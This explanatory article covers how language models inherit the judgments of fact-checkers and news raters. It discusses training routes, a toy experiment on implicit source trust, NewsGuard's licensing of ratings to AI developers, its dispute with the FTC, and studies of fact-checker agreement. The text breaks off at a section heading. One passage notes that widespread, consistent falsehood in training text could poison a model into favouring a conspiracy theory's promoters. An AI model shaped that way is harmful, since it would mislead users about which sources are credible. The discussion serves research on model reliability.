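# How Language Models Inherit the Verdicts of Fact-Checkers, Ratings Agencies and Curated Lists

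## How an outside organisation's verdict enters a language model

A rating institution is an organisation or community that publishes verdicts on claims, news outlets, groups, companies or countries for other people to rely on. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often encounter these verdicts because they learn from large collections of text and often search the web while they answer. An inherited verdict is a rating institution's judgment that a model repeats or acts on without attributing it. A model may be doing this when it calls a website unreliable or passes over it in a search.

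Rating institutions differ in what they judge. Fact-checkers judge single claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates politicians' statements on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". News raters judge whole outlets. The company NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100, and the website Media Bias/Fact Check grades outlets on factual accuracy and political leaning. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, lists organisations it regards as hate groups. In finance, Moody's grades the risk that a company or government will fail to repay its debts, while MSCI grades companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of often-discussed sources, with a note on how far editors may rely on each.

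### Four routes into a model

A developer builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model works through trillions of words and learns to predict what comes next. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using a much smaller set of example and graded answers, so that the model behaves like an assistant. Retrieval happens later, when someone uses the finished product. Software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's prompt before the model answers.

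The simplest way for a verdict to enter a language model is through training text that states or repeats it. Pretraining data contains fact-checks, newspaper articles that cite them, encyclopedia entries that describe some outlet as a conspiracy site, and forum arguments about all of these. A model that learns to predict such text can also learn the judgment. The text may not say who made that judgment, as when a journalist writes "the hate group" instead of "the group, which the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as a hate group".

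Developers use filters to discard most of the web pages they collect. For FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, developers used a language model, Llama 3, to rate more than 400,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small scoring program on those ratings. They kept only pages whose rounded score was 3 or higher, as *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes. Those ratings came from another model, but developers can also filter pages with a blocklist or source list from an outside organisation. A model trained on the remaining pages has no record of what the filter removed. Its training data includes less text from the outlets that scored badly, so it has less information about what they reported.

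In post-training, a verdict can influence how answers are graded. Suppose a developer pays people to compare pairs of answers, tells them to prefer answers that cite reputable outlets, and gives them a news rater's list to determine which outlets are reputable. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones the graders preferred, so it can learn to favour the outlets the list rates as reputable even if the list itself never appears in its training data.

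At search time, a rating can act in two places. The search software can demote or drop low-rated sites before passing results to the model, or it can include the rating for the model to take into account. Including it as a bare number may have little effect. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports a test in which inverting every confidence score attached to the retrieved text did not change accuracy over 3,000 questions. Source details had more effect. On a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts, adding source details and removing a distracting field raised the score by 0.049. About 60% of that gain came from the source details, even though the models made no explicit use of them. On a benchmark of facts that change over time, the same changes lowered the score by 0.040. One suggested explanation is that a credible name makes a model more likely to answer from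 memory when the retrieved text is inadequate.

Training text, data filters and post-training scores all affect a model's weights. If an institution revises a rating that entered the model in one of these ways, the model keeps the old one until the developer trains it again. A rating applied at search time doesn't change the weights, so the operator can replace it quickly. A developer that licenses a set of ratings, as NewsGuard's customers can, may use them at any of these points.

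### The facts in a verdict and the weights given to them

Anyone with access to a news outlet's archive can check whether it printed four particular false stories. Calling the outlet unreliable also requires deciding which faults count and how much, so two raters can agree on every fact and still rank outlets in opposite orders. In an imaginary example, the *Courier* printed four false stories last year and corrected all of them, while the *Ledger* printed one, never corrected it, and conceals who owns it. A rater who starts at 100 and takes off 10 points for each false story and 5 for hidden ownership gives the *Courier* 60 and the *Ledger* 85. A rater who instead takes off 2 points for each corrected false story, 20 for each uncorrected one, and 15 for hidden ownership gives the *Courier* 92 and the *Ledger* 65.

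A verdict is contestable when informed people can dispute its facts, its criteria or the weights given to them. A credit grade is less contestable than a place on a list of hate groups, because borrowers eventually repay or default, while no later event can show whether a group belonged on the list, which depends heavily on the definition used. News ratings fall somewhere between. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images judge news brands, compares those judgments with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It describes the site as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats agreement with it as agreement with "one professional standard". It is sensible to use any professional rating of a news outlet this way, as a benchmark that may itself be wrong.

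A single score also averages over subjects, so it can hide the fact that an outlet is careful about football but careless about vaccines. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), in its review of earlier work, treats the failure to account for the particular claim as a core limitation of ratings that give each source one global score. This limitation matters more for a model than for a subscriber to the ratings, who can open the rater's report and see which faults lowered the score. If a model's training data includes only the label "unreliable", the model lacks the rater's findings and the weight given to each.

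### How trust in a source combines with evidence

A source prior is how far a model trusts or favours a source before it looks at the content in front of it. Probability theory supplies a standard for what such a prior ought to do, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A claim with a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, or simply 4. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

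The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose an outlet reports that a mayor took a bribe, and one in five of its bribery stories turns out to be true. Before anyone reads the article, the odds that the story is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The article reproduces a bank record, and such records accompany true stories six times as often as false ones. The odds become 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. If the same record had appeared in an outlet that gets nine in ten such stories right, the odds would have been 9 × 6 = 54, a probability of about 98%. The source still affects the probability, but with the bank record, the story is more likely true than false in either outlet.

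Now suppose that the distrust came from one rater's verdict, that the claim would have even odds without it, and that the verdict should multiply those odds by 1/4. The model met the verdict three times in training: in the rater's own report, in an encyclopedia entry that cites the report, and in a news story that cites the encyclopedia. If it treats these as three independent findings, the odds fall to 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. The bank record raises them only to 6/64, a probability below 9%. The source prior will outweigh the article's evidence unless that evidence is at least 64 times likelier to accompany a true story than a false one. A prior this strong can be rational, and 9% would be the correct answer if the outlet really did get 64 out of 65 such stories wrong. But here the model has counted one judgment three times, which is an easy mistake to make when text repeats a verdict without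 naming its origin.

Actual models do not follow the rule closely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its hint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. A hint from a predictor that is right 0% of the time should rule out the hinted answer. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases, and they moved further for a predictor described as 1% accurate than for one described as 5% accurate.

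A model can go wrong with news outlets in how it estimates their reliability or in how it uses that estimate. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately. When models rated each outlet before updating their beliefs, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with external ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.089 with the external ones. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at using reliability. So a model may reproduce a rater's opinion of an outlet and still give it little weight when it updates on a claim from that outlet. Asking a model about a source therefore cannot replace a label-swap test, which keeps the content fixed and changes only the source label (the name, logo or web address that tells the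 model where the content comes from).

### An experiment with two invented sources

A model could learn how much to trust a source even if no sentence in its training data described that source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first circulated in 2023) that a model can learn this from how well the source's statements fit the rest of the data. They called the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text without being designed to.

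They began with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (weights), much smaller than today's commercial systems. They took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They then replaced the names with meaningless aliases, so that a question might ask what "xyz" did. They also wrote short definitions linking each alias to a name, such as xyz to Cleopatra. Every definition opened with a tag, a random six-character string that stood for a source. The strings meant nothing to the model in advance, so any later difference in how it treated them had to come from the training.

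In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, all as separate documents. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with the other tag never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag said xyz was Cleopatra, the answers in other documents described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions, for people and aliases that were new to it. This stage had no answers to check the definitions against, so the tag was the only clue to their accuracy. The team then asked the model about the new aliases and scored its replies against the definitions.

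The model did better on aliases introduced under the reliable tag, so it had learned more from that source, even though the second-stage definitions under both tags were equally accurate. The team called the differences "small but significant" across 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases.

In a variation closer to the bribery example, the researchers weakened the link between tag and accuracy in the first stage. When the tag predicted nothing, the model ignored it and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tag was a correct guide 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag more readily than right definitions with the usually unreliable one. This time the tag outweighed the evidence in what the model stored in its weights.

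The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. The team also found it in Llama 2 and in an image-recognition network they trained on handwritten digits. But it depended on the order of words in the definitions, and it disappeared in most orders that put the name before the alias. When the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions under a brand-new tag than on those under the trusted one. The researchers said they could not explain this result, which leaves open whether the model had learned to trust a good source or mainly to discount a bad one.

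There is also no settled account of the mechanism. One possible explanation is that, after first-stage training, learning a reliable definition adjusts the model in a similar direction to learning the matching answers, so learning the definition improves the answers too. The team measured this alignment but could not establish its cause. They also tried to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity. This failed in their standard set-up, which makes it unlikely that the model looks up the source as it answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the behaviour at a higher level as inference to an explanation, with the source's reliability as the hypothesis and the fit between its statements and the other documents as the evidence.

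The experiment used toy data and involved no rating institution, but its meaning of "reliable" carries over to inherited verdicts. "Reliable" meant consistent with the rest of the training text, and the model took up more of what a tag marked when the tag had met that standard. If the same thing happens at scale, a corpus full of one rater's judgments would lead a model to favour sources that agree with that rater, and a corpus full of a popular conspiracy theory would lead it to favour the theory's promoters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the conspiracy case as a way that widespread and consistent falsehood could poison a model. The rater case is an inference from their result.

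### Training with the source attached

Every definition Pythia was trained on had a tag, but ordinary pretraining data isn't labelled so consistently. Developers usually remove a document's source, author and date and keep only the text, according to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025). Outlets' names remain where an article mentions them, but models mostly have to tell sources apart by superficial features of style, according to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in models.

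Several groups have put source labels back into the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text concerned people who came up 100 times each; the rest was junk, drawn from 100 million people who hardly ever came up twice. The junk cut what the models learned about the useful people by as much as a factor of 20. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful document, much as "wikipedia.org" might mark a real page, shrank the loss to a factor of two, and tripling the exposure as well removed it. Nobody had told the models what the marker meant. But "useful" here meant frequently repeated, so the models were not sorting true statements from false ones.

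In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. They put each page's domain name above its text for the first 90% of training and left it off for the last 10%, so that the models would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one while using 33% less data. Putting a web address in the prompt also changed the model's behaviour. On a set of commonsense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

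The same team replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that an address mainly helps by grouping documents from one source. A model can therefore form a source prior from a website's own pages, without any rater's input, and that prior may look just like a rater's verdict. If a model and NewsGuard agree about an outlet, that alone doesn't show that the model's prior came from NewsGuard.

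Researchers disagree about how much the addresses help. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the results of the 90-to-10 method, which they said might be due to differences in data, models and tests. But when they mixed full web addresses in throughout training, a model needed only 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach the test scores that normally took 100 billion. This benefit appeared when the prompt contained five worked examples, but not when it contained none. Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had found a similar pattern with artificial languages. They also found that source information in training can worsen results when prompts are short, because the model becomes less able to infer what kind of document a short text comes from.

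Developers can also place a rating above a training document, where the web address would go. In the first study by Fan's group, adding FineWeb-Edu's quality scores there brought no improvement. In the follow-up, the scores helped about as much as web addresses when the researchers kept a decimal place instead of rounding to one of three levels. A model can therefore learn from a third party's score on a document, provided the score is fine-grained. A program assigned these scores for educational value, so whether a news rater's scores would work the same way remains to be tested.

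In *MAPLE*, the study closest to journalism, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles headed by web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census, and compared these models with others that received the same location details in the prompt but had trained without them. Training with these details raised the share of question pairs on which a model shifted towards the right answer for each country from 6.04% to 7.78% at one billion parameters, and from 21.36% to 24.13% at three billion. The gains are modest and concern geography, but a web address also identifies the newspaper, so the same training makes it possible for a model to learn how much to trust each outlet.

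Source information in training could also help with the missing attribution. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) gave every pretraining document an identifier, then taught the model to supply the identifier of the supporting document with each answer. A model trained this way could cite the fact-check or encyclopedia entry behind a judgment. *The SMeL Test* describes the models such efforts had produced by August 2025 as small proofs of concept without modern post-training.

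## NewsGuard's ratings as a product for AI developers

In February 2023 NewsGuard began offering its ratings to AI developers as training data. Steven Brill, the founder of Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, had started the company in 2018. Its earlier customers included readers, advertisers and search platforms. By February 2026 its staff had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in its lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

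### How a site gets its score

A NewsGuard analyst, who is a trained journalist, checks a site against nine criteria worth 100 points in total. Five criteria concern credibility and are worth 75 points, and the other four concern transparency and are worth 25. A site gets either all or none of the points for each criterion. In its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, NewsGuard accepts that this can make scores less precise but argues that partial credit isn't feasible when people rate thousands of sites.

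The heaviest criterion, worth 22 points, is whether a site avoids publishing false or egregiously misleading content "at a significant level". The analyst has to decide whether a visitor risks being misled on important topics, which takes more judgment than checking whether a site names its owner. Factual claims in opinion articles count, but the opinions don't. NewsGuard also lists failing this criterion as a reason for failing the next one, worth 18 points, on gathering and presenting information responsibly. A site can therefore lose 40 points from one finding of false content. If it passed everything else, it would score 60, the lowest score in the band that NewsGuard calls "Credible with Exceptions". Scores from 40 to 59 come with the advice "Proceed with Caution", and lower scores with "Proceed with Maximum Caution".

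An analyst who thinks a site may fail a criterion asks the publisher for comment before the rating appears. Senior editors then check the work, and NewsGuard publishes the rating with a "Nutrition Label", a written report that gives the result on each criterion, the evidence, the publisher's comments and the history of the score. Each label also names its writer and editors, so a publisher who disagrees with a score can dispute a specific finding with a named person. NewsGuard posts publishers' complaints on its website, takes no money from the sites it rates and aims to review every rating at least once a year.

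### Two outlets under two sets of weights

The published criteria show how much a site's rating depends on the points assigned to each criterion. Two hypothetical outlets, the *Star* and the *Gazette*, both report accurately. The *Star* mixes opinion into its news reports and runs headlines that overstate what the articles contain. The *Gazette* writes sober headlines and keeps opinion separate, but it conceals its owner, names no editor and prints no bylines. Both outlets meet all the other criteria.

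| Criterion | NewsGuard's points | Alternative points | Who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant false content | 22 | 22 | neither |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | neither |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | 12.5 | neither |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 7.5 | *Star* |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 5 | *Star* |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 15 | *Gazette* |
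| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | neither |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 7.5 | *Gazette* |
| Names its writers | 5 | 5 | *Gazette* |

Under NewsGuard's points, the *Star* loses 22.5 and scores 77.5, while the *Gazette* loses 17.5 and scores 82.5. The alternative weighting comes from a rater who worries about covert influence, because readers who open an article can see that its headline exaggerated but can't discover a hidden owner by reading it. This rater leaves the accuracy tests unchanged and moves only ten points, from headlines and opinion to ownership and editorial control. The *Star* then scores 87.5 and the *Gazette* 72.5.

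NewsGuard could answer that deceptive headlines mislead people every day, including those who never open the article, while a hidden owner does harm only by interfering. Both positions are reasonable, but a developer who accepted only outlets scoring at least 75 points would use both under NewsGuard's weights and drop the *Gazette* under the alternative.

### What NewsGuard sells to AI developers

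NewsGuard's 2023 product, with the slogan "Training Machines with Trust Data", combined its outlet ratings with a catalogue of false claims in circulation, then called Misinformation Fingerprints. NewsGuard (2023) suggested that developers use the data in supervised learning, which trains a model on examples of the desired behaviour. It also offered licences to show the scores beside the sources a chatbot cites.

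Veena McCoole set out the uses more fully for NewsGuard in *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data* (December 2023). McCoole wrote that developers could use the ratings to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) so that it cited trustworthy outlets and treated untrustworthy ones differently. They could also use the catalogue of false claims in guardrails, software that checks an answer after the model has produced it.

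These uses look very different to the user. TASS, the Russian state news agency, has a NewsGuard score of 15 out of 100. If a developer fine-tuned a model to avoid outlets with such scores, the model would inherit NewsGuard's verdict, and the user would get an answer without TASS in it and no sign of NewsGuard's influence. A guardrail built from the catalogue would instead block a particular false claim, whether it came from TASS or a respectable newspaper, though the user might still not learn who had judged it false. If the chatbot cites TASS and shows NewsGuard's score next to the link, the user can see who made the judgment, read the reasons and disagree.

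NewsGuard's May 2026 product is of this last kind. NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show scores and Nutrition Labels next to the sources cited in ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension adds the scores only in the subscriber's own browser and doesn't affect which sources the chatbot finds or how it uses them. The announcement's headline, that the ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses", could give the mistaken impression that OpenAI and Google had adopted them.

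Much less is public about the licences. McCoole names one AI customer, Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot was the first to get access to the data. She credits the data with making Copilot's answers on news topics more accurate but gives no measurements, and access alone doesn't show whether Microsoft used the ratings in training, in search or in a guardrail. NewsGuard lists AI companies among its licensees without naming them, and says on another page that "top AI companies" use its data. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models, if any, learned from the scores, even from studies that find models agreeing with NewsGuard.

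Updating a displayed score is also easier than retraining a model on the new one. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts, and a model trained on their old scores would not reflect those improvements.

### China Daily and Newsmax

The best-known criticism of this business is Sibarium (2026), *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, published on June 18, 2026, in the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site. Sibarium reported that NewsGuard rated *China Daily*, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American cable network. According to the headline, "many American news sources" scored below Chinese propaganda. Sibarium connected the ratings to the 2023 launch and explained that supervised learning influences how a model evaluates information, so developers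 who used the scores in supervised learning could pass the same preference on to a chatbot. He also questioned the judgment of the people in charge, noting that in 2020 Brill suggested that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax".

NewsGuard had answered the general charge of political bias four months earlier, in its court complaint. It attributed Newsmax's low score to failures to follow basic journalistic practices and pointed out that other conservative outlets, among them Fox News, the *National Review* and the *Washington Times*, score higher. It also listed conservative outlets that score higher than liberal ones: Fox News over MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* over the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* over the *Daily Kos*. The company added that it gets complaints from both sides. Within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives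 and another of bias in their favour. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it in 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that NewsGuard's ratings of the site were protected editorial opinion.

NewsGuard's pairs of outlets show that a conservative outlet doesn't always score below its liberal counterpart. They can't rule out a smaller bias, because NewsGuard picked them, just as its critic picked *China Daily* and Newsmax. The court ruled that NewsGuard may publish its opinion of Consortium News, but did not decide whether that opinion is right. A better test would be to give NewsGuard's analysts the same articles under a left-wing and a right-wing masthead and compare the scores.

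"More than twice as reliable" is also a poor reading of the numbers. A site that passed only the four transparency tests would score 25, twice the score of a site that passed only the corrections test, though both would have failed for false content. An outlet does not lose points for being state-owned if it discloses the ownership, although NewsGuard warns that a government-owned outlet may fail the 22-point test if it repeats its owner's falsehoods uncritically. A state newspaper could therefore outscore a private broadcaster on transparency without being any more accurate. The two Nutrition Labels would show whether this explains the gap between *China Daily* and Newsmax.

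But this defence of the score raises a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on it. If the total mixes openness with accuracy, a model trained only on the total may classify an outlet's reporting as reliable because the outlet labels its advertisements. A developer could avoid this by using the results for each criterion and weighting the accuracy tests to suit the task.

### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

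The charge of bias has also led to a legal dispute with the FTC, which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who was then a commissioner and has been chairman since January 2025, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. On May 20, 2025 the agency sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered records going back to the company's founding, including those on its methods, finances and customers.

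NewsGuard gave the FTC about 41,000 pages, asked it in January 2026 to cancel the demand, and sued on February 6 in the federal district court in Washington. It argues that the agency is punishing it for its opinions of news outlets, which the First Amendment protects, and that the demand is so broad that it violates the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In its complaint, NewsGuard put its legal costs at close to 30% of what it earns from helping advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. It said its share of the market for such tools was below 0.1%, too small for an antitrust case to make sense.

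The FTC refused to cancel the demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson wrote that it was one of seventeen still outstanding in an investigation of advertising boycotts. The FTC wanted to know whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to use lists of unsuitable publishers to coordinate where they placed ads. Other recipients hadn't published what NewsGuard had, and Ferguson took this as proof that the FTC would have sent NewsGuard the demand regardless of what it published. He described his earlier remarks as normal statements about enforcement priorities and said that nine months of investigation had apparently not affected what NewsGuard said in public.

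The two sides also disagree about the contents of a letter FTC staff sent on January 15, 2026. According to Ferguson, the staff narrowed four parts of the demand and accepted 26 of the 31 parts as satisfied. NewsGuard told the court that the staff repeated the most intrusive requests and still insisted on full compliance. The narrowed request about customers excluded individuals but covered organisations that use the reliability ratings, which would have included any AI developers among them. NewsGuard objected that officials could then pressure its customers too.

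In September 2025 the FTC approved Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic, which created the world's largest advertising agency, on condition that the merged company not direct clients' spending according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. In the final order, these include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and opinions about whether a publisher follows professional standards. *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary from R Street, a think tank that sides with NewsGuard, attributes the broader restriction to a 14-page comment from Newsmax. NewsGuard calls the result a blacklist.

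Under that condition, an assessment of accuracy counts as a viewpoint. NewsGuard denies any political bias, but its First Amendment argument also depends on the ratings being editorial judgments. It sells the same ratings to AI developers as "trust data". A developer who trains a model to treat them as facts about outlets is assuming something that neither side claims in court.

On April 15, 2026, the FTC (2026) and several states announced action against what they called collusion between the largest advertising agencies. A settlement put similar restrictions on three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, though the agencies may still follow such criteria when an advertiser explicitly asks. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC then told the court it no longer needed NewsGuard's records and withdrew the demand. The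 FTC also dropped similar demands to two other groups that track misinformation, Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made its position worse by giving more agencies reason to avoid its services.

Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC while the case continued. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge found the company had not shown irreparable harm. She left NewsGuard free to ask again. The company appealed immediately, and on October 6 appeal judges questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. The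 restrictions apply to advertising agencies, so AI developers can still license the ratings.

### Auditing the companies it sells to

NewsGuard also tests chatbots and publishes how often they repeat false claims, while offering their makers data that could help reduce those errors. When it launched its AI product, it cited its own test of ChatGPT, which had produced false or misleading text in response to 80 of 100 false narratives from NewsGuard's catalogue. When it announced the extension, it cited its regular monitor, in which ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news topics. It also sells AI companies confidential "Misinformation Risk Audits", which McCoole says use samples from the same catalogue.

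The obvious worry is that alarming audit results help NewsGuard sell its catalogue of false claims. Licensing the catalogue could also distort the results. If a developer built a guardrail that recognised the catalogue's entries, its chatbot would do better on an audit drawn from them, even if it were no better at rejecting false claims that NewsGuard hadn't listed. It could then outscore an equally careful rival that wasn't a customer. NewsGuard could address this by testing with claims it had never supplied to any developer, and by publishing the questions and answers so that others could grade them.

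In August 2026, NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, tested chatbots and search engines with questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and passed them on uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

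This is compatible with the monitor's 28.79%, since a chatbot that repeats three false claims in ten either corrects each of the other seven or declines to answer. Unlike the monitor, the NPR test compares chatbots with what people might use instead, and by that standard the chatbots did fairly well.

The next audit concerned partisan websites that present themselves as local news. NewsGuard's analysts published it in *Politico* on September 25, 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that at least one of the sites appeared in 48.2% of the answers. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7%, Meta AI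 at 37.5% and Grok at 29.2%. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard linked this difference to the progressive networks' much larger output at the time.

The percentages imply 24 answers for each chatbot, so one answer moves a chatbot's score by about four points. With so few answers, chance could shift a result like Copilot's by some 20 points in either direction. The order in the middle of the table means little, because Copilot and Perplexity each cited the sites only once more than Claude did. The gap between ChatGPT, which cited the sites in 17 answers, and Grok, at seven, is harder to attribute to chance. The analysts also chose questions that involved these sites, so 48.2% doesn't estimate how often the sites come up when voters ask about elections in general.

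Novaknown also cautions that NewsGuard sells labels meant to address this problem, and that *Politico* published the audit without independently repeating it. The audit measured what chatbots cited, not whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently because of them.

Its most useful finding is that only one of the 81 answers that cited one of the sites called the site partisan. This finding also depends least on NewsGuard's scoring, because who owns or funds a website is a matter of record that other people can check. In Alaska, a local newspaper, the *Juneau Independent*, had already identified American Independent Media as the publisher behind *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, as the one behind *The Alaska Navigator*. A chatbot could pass on those facts without adopting anyone's score.

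## Disputes over fact-checkers and the hate-group list

Informed people can dispute almost any rating, but some ratings cause far more disagreement than others. One way to identify the more disputed ratings is to count how often two raters who judged the same cases separately reached the same verdict.

### Two fact-checkers on the same claim

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes, best known for investigating rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact. A program compared the wording of the claims and matched 749 from Snopes to claims on PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of these (69.6%). The researchers read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction. Ben Carson, later a member of Donald Trump's cabinet, had written in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship.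 Snopes took this to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American, so they rated the same account of his words "Mostly True" and "Mostly False".

Most of the other mismatches had simple causes. Snopes uses ratings that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam", which explained 98 of them. Another 57 were pairs of similar sentences that made different claims. In 59 cases, the sites emphasised different parts of a claim. For example, both checked a rumour that members of Congress had just voted themselves a 21% pay rise, and both found that members had had no rise since 2009. Snopes rated the rumour "False", but PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. A model given only the labels would treat this as a disagreement, even though the two articles contain much the same facts.

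*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements from Trump's first term. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77.4% also appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. The two agreed less about how bad a falsehood was. The *Post*'s grades, which go up to four "Pinocchios", had a correlation of only 0.451 with PolitiFact's. For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

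The researchers reported almost complete agreement on whether a statement was false, but this was partly because the *Post*'s database contains only statements it judged false or misleading. A statement the *Post* had checked and found accurate would look like one it had never checked. As a partial safeguard, the team looked up 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found only one in the database. They also searched Snopes and FactCheck.org for 100 statements that PolitiFact had checked. Snopes had covered eight and FactCheck.org 21, with no conflicting verdicts.

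Fact-checkers agree less about statements in the middle of the scale. Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods but less well on ambiguous statements. A 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser, which Lee and colleagues review, found that three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

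### Which claims they choose to check

A fact-checker can get every verdict right and still give a misleading picture. Suppose two senators each make ten false claims a year, and a fact-checker investigates all ten of the first senator's but only four of the second's. The published record then contains ten false claims by the first senator and four by the second, and a model that learns from it may doubt the first senator more.

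Fact-checkers choose very different claims to check. Only 6.4% of the Snopes claims had a match at PolitiFact, and Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Post* had both checked only one statement in ten. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a collection of 880 sentences from US presidential debates that records which ones nine fact-checking sources picked. All nine picked the same sentence only once.

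Fact-checkers also seek out statements that seem dubious. PolitiFact asks whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong before checking it. In Lee's study, only 10.95% of PolitiFact's verdicts were "True" or "Mostly True", compared with 28.65% at Snopes. The share of a politician's checked statements that turn out false is therefore a poor measure of how often that politician lies.

The political objection is that fact-checkers scrutinise one side more closely. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 35,014 checks by PolitiFact and Snopes for "asymmetries" in the false statements they pick up about politicians. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) studied three American and three Indian organisations. Even a clear asymmetry in published checks could arise either because fact-checkers scrutinise one side more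 closely or because that side says more false things. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check a random sample of politicians' statements. Markowitz and colleagues tried a rougher comparison with Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, but PolitiFact had rated only 11 of the statements half true or worse.

### Ratings of outlets, companies and debts

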